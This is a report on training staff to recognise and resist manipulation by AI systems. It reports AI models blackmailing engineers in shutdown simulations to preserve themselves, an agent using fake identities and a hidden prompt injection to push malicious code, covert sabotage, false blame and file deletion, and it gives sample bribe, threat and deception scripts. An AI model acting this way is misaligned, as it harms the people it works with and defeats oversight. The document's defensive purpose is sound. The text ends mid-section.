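# Training employees to recognise and resist manipulation by AI systems

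## What anti-manipulation training is and what it guards against

Anti-manipulation training prepares people who work with AI systems in case a system tries to manipulate them. Manipulation here means influence by an AI system that moves an employee towards an outcome harmful to the employee or the employer, whether by incentives, persuasion or deception. A course may teach staff to notice such influence or resist it, or may just give them rules for handling important requests from AI systems.

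The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a real case in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. According to the report, a model working on a test exercise that summer tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

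### Why employees are targets

Code that a stranger offers to an open-source project is added only if a maintainer accepts it, which gives the stranger a reason to pressure the maintainer. Similarly, company staff hold the passwords, grant the permissions and approve the changes. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* on this point. Employees remain the final decision-makers, so an AI system that cannot break through a technical barrier may still get past it by manipulating the employee who controls it.

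They write about AI developers that use their own models internally. The worst outcome they consider is an employee copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to a server the company doesn't control. In less serious cases, an employee might hand over sensitive information, widen the model's access, or argue on its behalf in internal meetings. Most workplaces have no model weights, but the same argument applies, with lower stakes, to their customer records, payment approvals and administrator accounts.

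Some features of office work make it easier for an AI system to manipulate employees. In technical work, the system can have much more information than the employee, who may then miss its false statements. It can also use competitive pressure as an excuse for skipping a precaution. One system may talk to people in every role and at every level of a company, without tiring. Dassanayake and colleagues add that persuasion and selective omission often look the same as helpful assistance, and that a manipulation attempt can be spread over many conversations, none of which is alarming by itself.

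In 2025, they thought existing systems were unlikely to be able to carry out an advanced manipulation attack, and they noted that nobody had tested in a realistic setting whether a model would pursue a goal of its own in this way. The 2026 incident changes that picture somewhat. It involved real people and lasted several days, and AISI described it as the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had given the model open internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. Models went out of bounds in only ten of the 122 runs of the exercise. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, as its developer, Anthropic, confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such attempts do happen, but these figures can't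 be used to estimate how often an ordinary employee will meet one.

### Where the manipulation comes from

An AI model may have a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users. Dassanayake and colleagues call a system misaligned when it acts autonomously on such a goal, and they say the goal could survive training if the training never penalises it or the model learns to conceal it. Nearly any such goal would give the system a reason to escape the restrictions that employees administer. In simulated tests, a model facing replacement has resorted to blackmail.

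Alternatively, the assistant may be working for someone other than its user. The business that operates it can give it instructions that the user never sees. An outside attacker can plant instructions in a web page, document or piece of code that the assistant will later read, a technique called prompt injection. The model in the July incident also tried this, unsuccessfully. It left a hidden instruction for the maintainer's own AI coding assistant, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

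A model can also learn to manipulate through training, without having a secret goal or serving a secret employer. Developers tune many models on user approval, which is an imperfect sign of benefit. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which models optimised for user feedback learned to win good ratings from vulnerable users by encouraging them in harmful things, while behaving properly with everyone else. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, raised a related concern about training that optimises for short-term preferences. In the long-running studies she presented, people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

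The July incident fits none of these descriptions neatly. According to AISI, nobody had told the model to deceive, and the deception was a by-product of its attempt to complete its assigned task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports later simulations of the situation with several models. Most continued the attack under conditions in which they stated, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 also often wrote in its reasoning, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was a simulated character. A legitimate task can therefore lead to manipulation, and a system may describe its conduct as harmless while engaging in it.

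Malice is a poor sign to teach employees to look for, because they cannot tell whether a system is acting on an unintended goal, a planted instruction or a bad habit, and asking it about its motives will not settle the matter. They can see what the system requests and how it presses the request.

### Three types of manipulation

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentivisation, persuasion and deception. Incentivisation changes what a person stands to gain or lose, so that complying with the system becomes the rational choice. It is called inducement when the system offers a reward and coercion when it makes a threat. Persuasion changes the person's beliefs or values, so that they act of their own accord. Rational persuasion uses reasons that are valid, or at least look valid, while non-rational persuasion exploits emotional, social or cognitive tendencies. Deception causes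 a false belief, either explicitly, by stating something false, or implicitly, by omitting contrary evidence.

Suppose an AI assistant can read a company's servers and tries to get an engineer to let it change them too. It could do this in at least six ways.

| Type | Subtype | What the assistant tells the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Incentivisation | Inducement | With the permission, it could finish the engineer's overdue project tonight, and the engineer could take the credit. |
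| Incentivisation | Coercion | It has seen the engineer's messages to a recruiter, and would prefer not to mention them in the weekly team summary. |
| Persuasion | Rational | Last month, repairs that it had already written waited forty minutes on average for a human to apply them. |
| Persuasion | Non-rational | The two of them have come through a hard year together, and it is hurtful that the engineer still hesitates. |
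| Deception | Explicit | The security team approved the change this morning. (The team did no such thing.) |
| Deception | Implicit | The permission will let it apply repairs. (It leaves out that the permission will also let it switch off the log of its own actions.) |

The engineer's state of mind differs from row to row. The engineer may give in to the offer or the threat while still thinking that granting the permission is a bad idea. If the argument or appeal succeeds, the engineer believes that granting it is right. If the deception succeeds, the engineer may believe the same, but based on a mistaken understanding of the facts.

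The engineer's options also differ in each case. One call to the security team can expose the invented approval. The omission is harder to catch because there is no statement to check, so the engineer has to think of a question that the assistant has given no reason to ask. The figure of forty minutes may be accurate, in which case checking it will only make the assistant's argument more convincing.

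That small example is confined to a single conversation. Dassanayake and colleagues list 38 techniques in rough order of complexity, beginning with logical argument, friendly small talk and simple compliments. Some of the later ones take time. A system may secure a small agreement and then build a larger one on it, wear down a person's confidence until they rely on its judgement, or repeat an altered version of events until the person remembers it that way. In one of their scenarios, an assistant that does safety research first earns credibility through useful work. It then presents wider access as the way to faster breakthroughs, and answers any hesitation by pointing to its record and to the suffering that delay might cause. It gradually gains a group of advocates among the staff, all of whom believe they are advancing safety.

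### The proposed training

Dassanayake and colleagues propose combining employee training with technical defences, such as automated monitoring of what the AI system tells staff. For every type of manipulation, they advise teaching employees not to trust the system, to report suspected manipulation, and to discuss important decisions about the system's access and powers with colleagues and superiors.

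The rest varies by type, because they expect both detection and the right response to vary. They consider incentivisation relatively easy to spot and report, so the training would aim to make employees less exposed to it. Employees would learn to keep personal or compromising information away from the system, so that it has less to threaten them with. The company would also encourage staff to disclose financial difficulties, since someone short of money is easier to bribe. They consider persuasion harder to spot, and would teach employees about common persuasion tactics and known cognitive biases (systematic tendencies in judgement, such as favouring evidence for what one already believes). They consider deception very difficult to spot by its nature, and would have employees scrutinise the system's claims, push for more evidence, and ask to hear the other side of the argument.

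Dassanayake and colleagues did not test their proposal, and they state that nobody has yet demonstrated that their protective measures, including training, are effective. They predict that education about biases "will likely reduce" the effect of persuasion. They are less confident about having employees ask for evidence and the other side of an argument, which they expect may weaken the manipulation or may only make it easier for the technical layers to catch. They doubt that experiments on human participants are feasible for blackmail, bribery and coercion, and suggest that another AI system might have to stand in for the employee.

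Even before any testing, there is reason to favour the rule about discussing access decisions, because it can work on manipulation that nobody noticed. An engineer who takes every request for wider permissions to a colleague will do so whether or not the assistant's message seemed suspicious. In contrast, employees can report only what they have spotted, and lessons on biases depend on someone seeing the bias at work in the moment. But if the colleague has spent the week talking to the same assistant, their second opinion may also come from the assistant. The discussion is most useful when the colleague can check the facts through a route that the AI system does not control.

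### Disputes over the classification

Many writers would take rational persuasion off the list. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. On this view, the engineer who grants the permission after weighing an accurate figure about delays has been persuaded rather than manipulated. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, complained that current definitions of AI persuasion were unclear. Inconsistent use of the terms supports their complaint, since their framework treats manipulation as part of persuasion while Dassanayake and colleagues do the reverse.

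The wider definition depends on the outcome of the influence. For Dassanayake and colleagues, a manipulation attack steers employees towards outcomes that benefit the misaligned system and harm the employee or the company. A sound argument can do that as well as a bad one, because the system need only select the true facts that support its goal. In a large experiment that Simon describes, the models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive.

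Dassanayake and colleagues concede that this creates a difficulty, because rational persuasion looks clear, logical and well structured, which is how people want an AI system to behave. In their hardest case, a system convinces an employee that the system has moral standing and is wronged by its restrictions. The employee acts entirely in good faith, and Dassanayake and colleagues decline to comment on whether the system's claims are valid. If the claims were true and the system sincere, "manipulation" might not be the right word for what it did.

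For a workplace, the wider definition is still more useful. A course that left out rational persuasion would teach staff to look for bad technique, but not what to do when a dangerous request came with an accurate, well-argued case. But the course should not teach that good arguments are suspect, which would make employees worse at their jobs. A good argument is a reason to consider a request, and whether one person should decide on it alone depends on the size of the request.

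Gausen instead divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Her scheme has no category for bribes and threats, but it has a separate one for attachment, whereas Dassanayake and colleagues include rapport and dependency under emotional persuasion. The choice of scheme affects what a course would cover. Attachment builds up over months of pleasant exchanges, and an employee who has learned to examine messages one at a time may never find one that caused it.

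The types also mix in practice, and Dassanayake and colleagues label ten of their 38 techniques "combined". One is blackmail with forged material, which is a threat based on a lie. Another is creating the false impression that many people already agree, as the model in the July incident did. A second account under its control joined the public discussion and vouched for the code, which misrepresented who was speaking and also appealed to people's tendency to go along with others. Even a plain message can be hard to classify. "I could finish this tonight if I had the permission" is an offer, but it may also be a true and relevant fact about the work. Omissions are hard to classify too, because every useful summary leaves something out, and the question is whether the missing part would have changed the decision. Staff should therefore not have to name the type before they act. The classification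 is more useful to the person designing the course, who can use it to check that the lessons cover bribes as well as flattery.

### Recognition, resistance and discernment

A course could improve three separate things. Recognition is noticing that a message is manipulative. Resistance is not being swayed by the message, whether or not the employee notices the manipulation. Discernment is telling manipulative or false messages from honest ones, rather than distrusting every message.

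The July incident shows that someone can recognise an attack and still be argued into doubting that judgement. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed code was malicious, and the model's accounts argued back. SC Media reports that Demir did not realise the other parties were AI agents and began to doubt the warning after reading their replies. Demir had recognised the malicious code but not the staged agreement among the accounts, which nearly changed Demir's mind. Demir then checked the code outside the discussion, by running it in an isolated environment and using an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. Running the code was the stronger check, because the AI model was Claude, from the same family as the attacker.

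Employees can also resist manipulation without recognising it. An engineer who always refers access requests to a colleague may turn away a skilful manipulation without suspecting one. With threats, the usual problem may be that people recognise the manipulation but give in anyway, since a blackmail victim knows exactly what is going on.

A course can appear to succeed while reducing employees' discernment. One simple measure of discernment is the share of manipulative messages a person rejects minus the share of honest messages they reject. For example, suppose an employee receives 100 recommendations from an AI system, ten of them manipulative. Before the course, the employee rejects five of the ten manipulative recommendations (50%) and nine of the 90 honest ones (10%), a difference of 40 points. After the course, the employee rejects eight of the ten (80%) but also 45 of the 90 (50%),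 a difference of 30 points. The employee has become more suspicious but less able to tell good advice from bad. An evaluation that used only manipulative messages would show only the improvement from 50% to 80%.

The general rule not to trust the AI system carries this risk, and how much it matters depends on the decision. When the system requests wider access, a mistaken refusal usually leads to a delay and a conversation, so blanket suspicion is acceptable. If staff applied the same suspicion to the hundreds of small questions they put to an assistant every week, they would lose most of the benefit of having one.

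The three abilities also matter to different degrees for each type of manipulation. Bribes and threats are fairly easy to recognise, so a course has to work on resistance and on reducing what the system can offer or threaten. A good lie has no signs for the employee to recognise, and willpower doesn't help someone who believes it, so the course has to teach employees to check facts elsewhere. Discernment matters most for persuasion, because the honest and manipulative versions of a message can be identical word for word.

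## Offers and threats from an AI system

An AI assistant can use offers or threats to get wider permissions from an engineer who still thinks granting them is a bad idea. Lessons about faulty reasoning therefore do little to help employees resist these tactics, because an employee who gives in may be reasoning well about a bad situation.

### What a system can offer or threaten

An offer or threat works only if the employee believes that the system can and will carry it out, which depends mostly on what the company has given it access to. An office assistant can finish someone's overdue work, pass on what it has read about a colleague or draft a flattering performance review. It can pay money only if it controls an account. Dassanayake and colleagues also consider much bigger bribes, in which a system promises ambitious staff at an AI company extreme future gain, and a few might accept. Such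 a promise is hard to rely on because the employee has no way to enforce it after helping the system.

Small favours are more believable than large ones, and a system can time them so that cooperation becomes a habit. It can also make an act easier instead of rewarding it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a Claude Opus 4.5 agent believed that its company was misreporting a safety result. The company had blocked the agent from contacting outsiders. The agent told a hesitant employee (played by another AI model) that it would hand over every document it had if the employee decided to act. It then helped the employee word a message to researchers at other companies so that it would pass for a routine technical question.

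To threaten an employee, an AI system needs something damaging and a way to use it. It may learn a secret from the employee over many friendly conversations, piece one together from public information, or find one in the company's files. An assistant that can send email can easily carry out a threat to disclose a secret, while one that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do so. A system can also make threats without a secret if, for example, it runs a team's software releases and could stop running them the night before a deadline.

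### Why most of these attempts are visible, and the hint that is not

An employee who doesn't understand a threat or a bribe has no reason to comply, whereas a lie works only while the employee doesn't recognise it as one. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore expect automated monitoring of conversations to work best on explicit promises and threats.

Early tests fit this expectation. Anthropic found that when Claude Opus 4 acted to preserve itself in simulations, it nearly always described its actions openly. But that model, from May 2025, also failed whenever testers asked it to do something harmful unobtrusively. More recent models can be less obvious. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with a research project it objected to.

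A system can also apply pressure without stating a threat. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a system that signals that it has compromising information, separately indicates a preferred outcome, and leaves the employee to connect the two. Suppose an assistant mentions on Monday that it saw an engineer's messages to a recruiter and left them out of the team summary. On Wednesday it asks whether the engineer has thought any more about the permissions. Each message is innocent by itself, so a monitor that reads them one at a time would probably pass both. The engineer cannot tell whether the assistant was being tactful or making a threat.

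A workable rule is for staff to report any case in which a system brings up private information with someone and also asks that person for something, even if the two come days apart. This will produce false alarms, because an assistant that reads calendars and mail will sometimes mention private matters for ordinary reasons. Staff reports should describe what happened and need not accuse the system of anything.

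### Blackmail in simulated tests

The best-known evidence comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that Anthropic published with the model. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

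The testers left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement, because when it had other options it strongly preferred to argue its case openly, for example by emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore comes from one scenario built to draw out blackmail, and it cannot serve as an estimate of how often office assistants blackmail people. The engineer was also fictional, so the test did not measure how many real engineers would give in to the threat.

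A larger study later in 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Each model worked as an email agent, learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and found evidence of the executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The behaviour was not peculiar to one company's training, although this scenario was as contrived as the first.

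According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed this test without blackmailing anyone. In the longer technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier models' blackmail to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had hardly covered models that act through tools. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

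Perfect scores call for caution because developers can train a model on scenarios that resemble the test, which may improve the score without changing much else. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. None of the other released models had been trained on such scenarios, so their perfect scores are better evidence of a general change. Any perfect score may also depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of that suspicion, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

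Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. In its later 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Neither of these broad judgements gives a blackmail rate, and a good record for Claude does not show that an assistant bought from another developer will behave well.

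A person can also make the threat with an AI assistant's help. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file so that its user could blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. An employee who receives such a threat may not know whether a colleague or an AI system sent it, and needs the same advice in either case.

### A real pressure campaign

In February 2026 an autonomous AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement for a task that, Willison (2026) notes, the project had labelled a "good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine because the project required that a human understand any new code.

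The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, it had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information, and presented invented details as fact. The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month and, according to The Decoder, denied commissioning the article or reading it before it appeared.

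Lynch and colleagues call the article an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. The article attacked him without first stating a bargain such as "accept the code or I publish", but such an attack might still make a maintainer reconsider, or make the next one hesitate to refuse. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual but thought it would work today against the right person. Because the article included invented details, having nothing to hide is only a partial defence.

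### What to teach staff

The first piece of advice, to share no compromising material with the assistant, has to cover more than what people type into it. In the Opus 4 test, the model learned of the engineer's affair from emails, not from the engineer. Staff should keep private matters out of every mailbox, calendar and shared folder that the assistant can search, and the company should limit what it can search. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a weaker, more trusted AI system to remove personal details from the assistant's memory, though they expect it to delete some useful information too. None of these measures protects against threats that use forgeries or facts that are already public.

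Employees should also disclose financial or personal pressure early. Once an employee has told the company about a serious debt, a threat to reveal it to the company no longer works, and the employee may get help that makes a bribe less tempting. The threat of telling other people remains, however, and employers should not demand to know about private matters such as an affair. It should be enough for an employee to tell someone in confidence that they are under pressure, without giving details.

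An employee who receives an offer or threat from an AI system should not bargain with it privately. This means not haggling or stalling, and not asking the system to delete the information it has, because the employee could not confirm the deletion. It is usually best not to reply at all. An employee who announces a plan to report the system gives it a chance to act first.

The employee should then save the record where the system cannot change it, even if the conversation is embarrassing. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely named an employee as the approver of unauthorised changes, and later deleted files when it learned that it could lose its access because of the changes. A separate copy also protects the employee if somebody later disputes their account.

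An employee who receives a threat from an AI assistant should report it at once, through a channel the assistant cannot read. The company may be able to cut off the assistant's email access before it carries out the threat, which an employee acting alone usually cannot do.

### The cost of giving in

Suppose that exposure would cost an employee 10, in whatever units the employee cares about, and that meeting the system's demand would cost 6. Paying looks cheaper. But the system still has the secret afterwards and can come back. If each payment is followed by another demand with probability 0.5, an employee who always pays can expect a total cost of

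6 + (0.5 × 6) + (0.5² × 6) + … = 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12.

In this example, always paying is worse than exposure. Paying once and then refusing is also worse, because its expected cost is 6 + (0.5 × 10) = 11, compared with 10 for exposure. With these costs, always paying is better than exposure only if the chance of another demand is below 0.4.

Giving in to the first demand also tends to make the employee's position worse. An employee who has secretly widened a system's permissions now has that to hide as well. If this raises the harm from exposure from 10 to 15, while the expected harm from continuing to comply is still 12, the employee is now better off complying with the second demand, even though it would have been better to refuse the first.

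Reporting offers a way out if the employee can predict what will follow. An employee who expects to be sacked may rate the harm from reporting at 10 or more and keep quiet. Suppose the company guarantees that nobody will lose their job over a promptly reported demand or the secret behind it. Only some embarrassment then remains, rated at 3. There may still be a 20% chance that the system carries out its threat before anyone stops it, which adds 0.2 × 10 = 2. The expected harm from reporting is then 5, less than the harm from giving in once, so reporting is the better choice even for an employee who is convinced that the system will never ask again.

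A weaker form of the guarantee should cover employees who have already given in to a threat. If reporting late leaves them 8 worse off overall, they still have a reason to stop complying, but at 15 they have a reason to continue. However, a company cannot promise to overlook crimes, and it has to allow for someone inventing a threat to excuse their own misconduct. The numbers are illustrative, and a frightened person is unlikely to work through them, which is a reason to teach the conclusion beforehand and put the leniency rule in writing.

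### Evidence from human insiders

Spy agencies have traditionally summed up the reasons people betray an employer as money, ideology, compromise and ego, or MICE. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that AI models have probably learned this literature in training. Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), found that money and divided loyalties were much more common motives than coercion, and that most of the spies had volunteered. For a workplace course, this suggests spending at least as much time on bribes and grievances as on blackmail, and preparing for employees who approach the AI system first. The comparison is limited because the study could only include known cases, so it may be missing people who quietly gave in to blackmail, and because a foreign government can pay in cash, which most AI assistants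 can't.

The US government already requires the kind of disclosure recommended here. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, people with security clearances must report attempts to blackmail, coerce or entice them into giving up classified information. They must also report certain signs of financial trouble, such as debts more than 120 days overdue. Under companion guidelines, officials deciding who keeps a clearance count it in a person's favour if they have promptly corrected a concealment or taken steps to make themselves less vulnerable to duress. This leniency is discretionary, so it is weaker than the guarantee in the calculation above.

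American aviation comes closer to guaranteeing that people who report themselves will not be punished. A pilot who reports an unintentional rule violation to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. Both systems show that large organisations can run such rules, but not how much betrayal the rules prevent, because the rules apply to everyone and leave no comparison group.

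Integrity training has some experimental support. In *Proud to Belong*, Harris, Borcan and colleagues randomly assigned traffic police officers in Ghana to an ethics course that encouraged them to see themselves as agents of change. Twenty months later, the trained officers cheated less in a game played for money, an unusually long-lasting effect for a training course. But nobody in the game offered the officers a bribe or threatened them, and the course aimed to build professional pride, which may do little for someone afraid of exposure. No published trial appears to have tested whether any course helps employees refuse bribes or resist threats from an AI system.

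### Deals that a company might make with an AI system

A rule against bargaining with AI systems may seem to conflict with proposals to do so deliberately. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that even a system with goals of its own might cooperate if it could trust people's promises. A company could reward the system for providing evidence about its own misalignment, showing its full abilities in tests, or doing safety research. The reward might be computing time or money for causes the system favours, with oversight to stop it from using either to gain control.

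The main obstacle to making deals with AI systems is credibility. Researchers constantly place models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to doubt any offer. Redwood Research therefore suggests, tentatively, that companies never deceive AI systems about deals, reserve a special phrase for statements they guarantee to be honest, and compensate systems that are harmed by helping.

Such a deal differs from a bribe in who makes the offer and who has the right to accept it. The company would be trading its own resources, under supervision, for something meant to reduce risk. An employee who grants permissions in return for a favour is secretly trading away something that belongs to the company. Redwood Research suggests that companies make rules about what employees may tell AI systems in these situations, and it does not extend its protection to offers from criminals or foreign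 adversaries.

One of its categories is less clear-cut. It recommends that companies allow for a concerned third party who offers an AI system something it wants, perhaps out of sympathy for what they see as an oppressed class of beings. An employee who has come to believe that the company is mistreating its system might identify with that description. But although the employee has access that an outsider lacks, neither that access nor their sympathy gives them the authority to make a deal.

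Staff can apply the distinction between offers and threats without judging whether an offer is a good one. They decline to negotiate and pass the offer to someone with the authority to consider it. This may also suit the system, since Claude Opus 4 tended to plead its case openly when it could. Companies could test, without putting any employee under threat, whether a dependable route for such pleas would make blackmail at work less likely.

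## Persuasion by AI systems and how staff should respond

An employee who has been persuaded believes the decision is right, so they see nothing to report and may defend it to colleagues. Staff can learn to spot some persuasion tactics, but they also need a way to handle large requests that works even when they have spotted nothing.

### Tactics a course should name

Non-rational persuasion works on people's emotions, their readiness to follow others, or mental shortcuts such as sticking with an earlier choice. Suppose an AI assistant that prepares a company's software releases tries to get the release manager to approve one without the usual second human review. Every line in the table is an attempt to get that approval. Honest colleagues also mention deadlines and experts, so the last column gives the conditions under which the line would be a fair point.

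| Pressure | Tactic | What the assistant writes | When it would be a fair point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Flattery | "You catch more than the reviewers do. A second pair of eyes is wasted on your releases." | Never by itself, because the review exists for good managers as well. |
| Emotional | Induced dependence | "Don't bother with the logs, they're a mess. I can always tell you what's in them." | The manager can still read the logs, and sometimes does. |
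| Social | Appeal to authority | "The head of security thinks second reviews are a formality for changes this small." | The head of security confirms it. |
| Social | False consensus | "The other teams all dropped this step in the spring." | The other teams confirm it, and their releases carry similar risks. |
| Cognitive | Urgency | "If this isn't out by six, customers lose the whole weekend." | Someone other than the assistant set the deadline, and missing it would do real harm. |
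| Cognitive | Small commitments that grow | "You waived the review for Monday's spelling fix and Tuesday's new logo. This is the same sort of thing." | The manager would have approved this release if it had been the first request. |

Flattery is a poor warning sign of manipulation because many assistants flatter everyone. VentureBeat reported that Google DeepMind researchers list praise, mirroring and expressions of shared interest among the ways AI builds trust, and warn that apparent empathy can make a working exchange more like a relationship. Staff can discount praise and also invite less of it. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper AISI published in April 2026, found that the phrasing of a user's input affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. As the title suggests, a manager will probably learn more by asking what could go wrong with a release than by saying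 it looks fine.

Asking for small commitments works because people compare each request with the last one. Changing a logo is only slightly riskier than fixing a spelling mistake, and changing the payment page may seem only slightly riskier than changing a logo. Comparing each request with the original rule is more useful.

Dependence builds more slowly. In the studies Gausen presented, moderately relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment. Those studies were about companionship and may not apply to an office, but they are a reason not to teach staff to look only for effusive assistants. At work, the greater danger may be that people lose the ability to check what the assistant tells them. A team can test for this by occasionally doing a task without the assistant.

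A phone call can reveal whether the claims about the head of security and the other teams are false, but these claims can also persuade when they are true. Every other team may really have dropped the review, but the release manager's team may be the only one that handles card payments and so may still need the review.

### One-sided arguments that look like good help

The assistant could leave out all of this pressure and write, "The second review has delayed each of the last thirty releases by a day, and it found no faults in any of them." An honest assistant might well send this message. Suppose the message is accurate but omits that an earlier review caught a fault that would have exposed customers' card details.

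A hypothetical example shows how much an accurate argument can mislead. The review takes one day of work per release and catches a serious fault in one release out of 40, and each such fault would otherwise take 60 days to fix. Skipping the review therefore adds an average of 60 / 40 = 1.5 days of work per release, which is more than the day it saves. Yet the chance of seeing no serious fault in thirty releases in a row is (39/40)³⁰, or about 47%, so the clean record is unsurprising even though the review is worth keeping.

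Nothing in the wording would alert the manager, but a course can still teach staff to notice that the argument, however good, ends in a request to remove a safeguard.

### Experiments on assistants with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant needs special tactics to manipulate people. Each of 233 participants talked with one of three assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about imaginary decisions, which involved either purchases or personal difficulties such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns. The first assistant was neutral. The second had hidden instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions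 plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the purchase decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the personal decisions, the rates were about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one.

The list of tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches, although it did move people's ratings somewhat further in the purchase decisions. It also made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those who used the third assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the second. Most people still found both assistants helpful. A course that teaches only tactics would prepare staff for the assistant that is easier to detect,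 but not for the other one, which does about as much harm.

In the personal decisions, the third assistant tried to make the person feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in 5%. It used urgency in 3% of its replies about purchases and hardly at all elsewhere. Lessons that focus on bullying and false deadlines could miss most of what this assistant did, though another model might behave differently.

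These participants chose between products without names or brands, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments from Google DeepMind in which some choices appeared to have real consequences. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, finance and health.

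Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100, for example on how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants then rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

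The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people
- casting doubt on the person's surroundings
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the public policy studies, an AI judge found at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not.

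More frequent cues did not reliably produce larger effects. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the versions. In finance, both versions were better than the cards at reversing people's views and getting them to stake their bonus, again with no significant difference between the versions. The openly manipulative instructions did help to strengthen financial views that people already leaned towards and to reverse views on health. In health, the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

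People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt because the person was already resisting. Even so, an employer can't judge how dangerous a conversation was by counting manipulative phrases. A company with offices abroad also shouldn't assume that results from one country hold in another, since results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

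### AI compared with professional persuaders

Those experiments compared AI with cards or with a neutral assistant, not with a skilled human. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), AISI reviews two years of its own research, covering dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Its largest project covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues. In that project, according to Simon, a conversation moved people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message.

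*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

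The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

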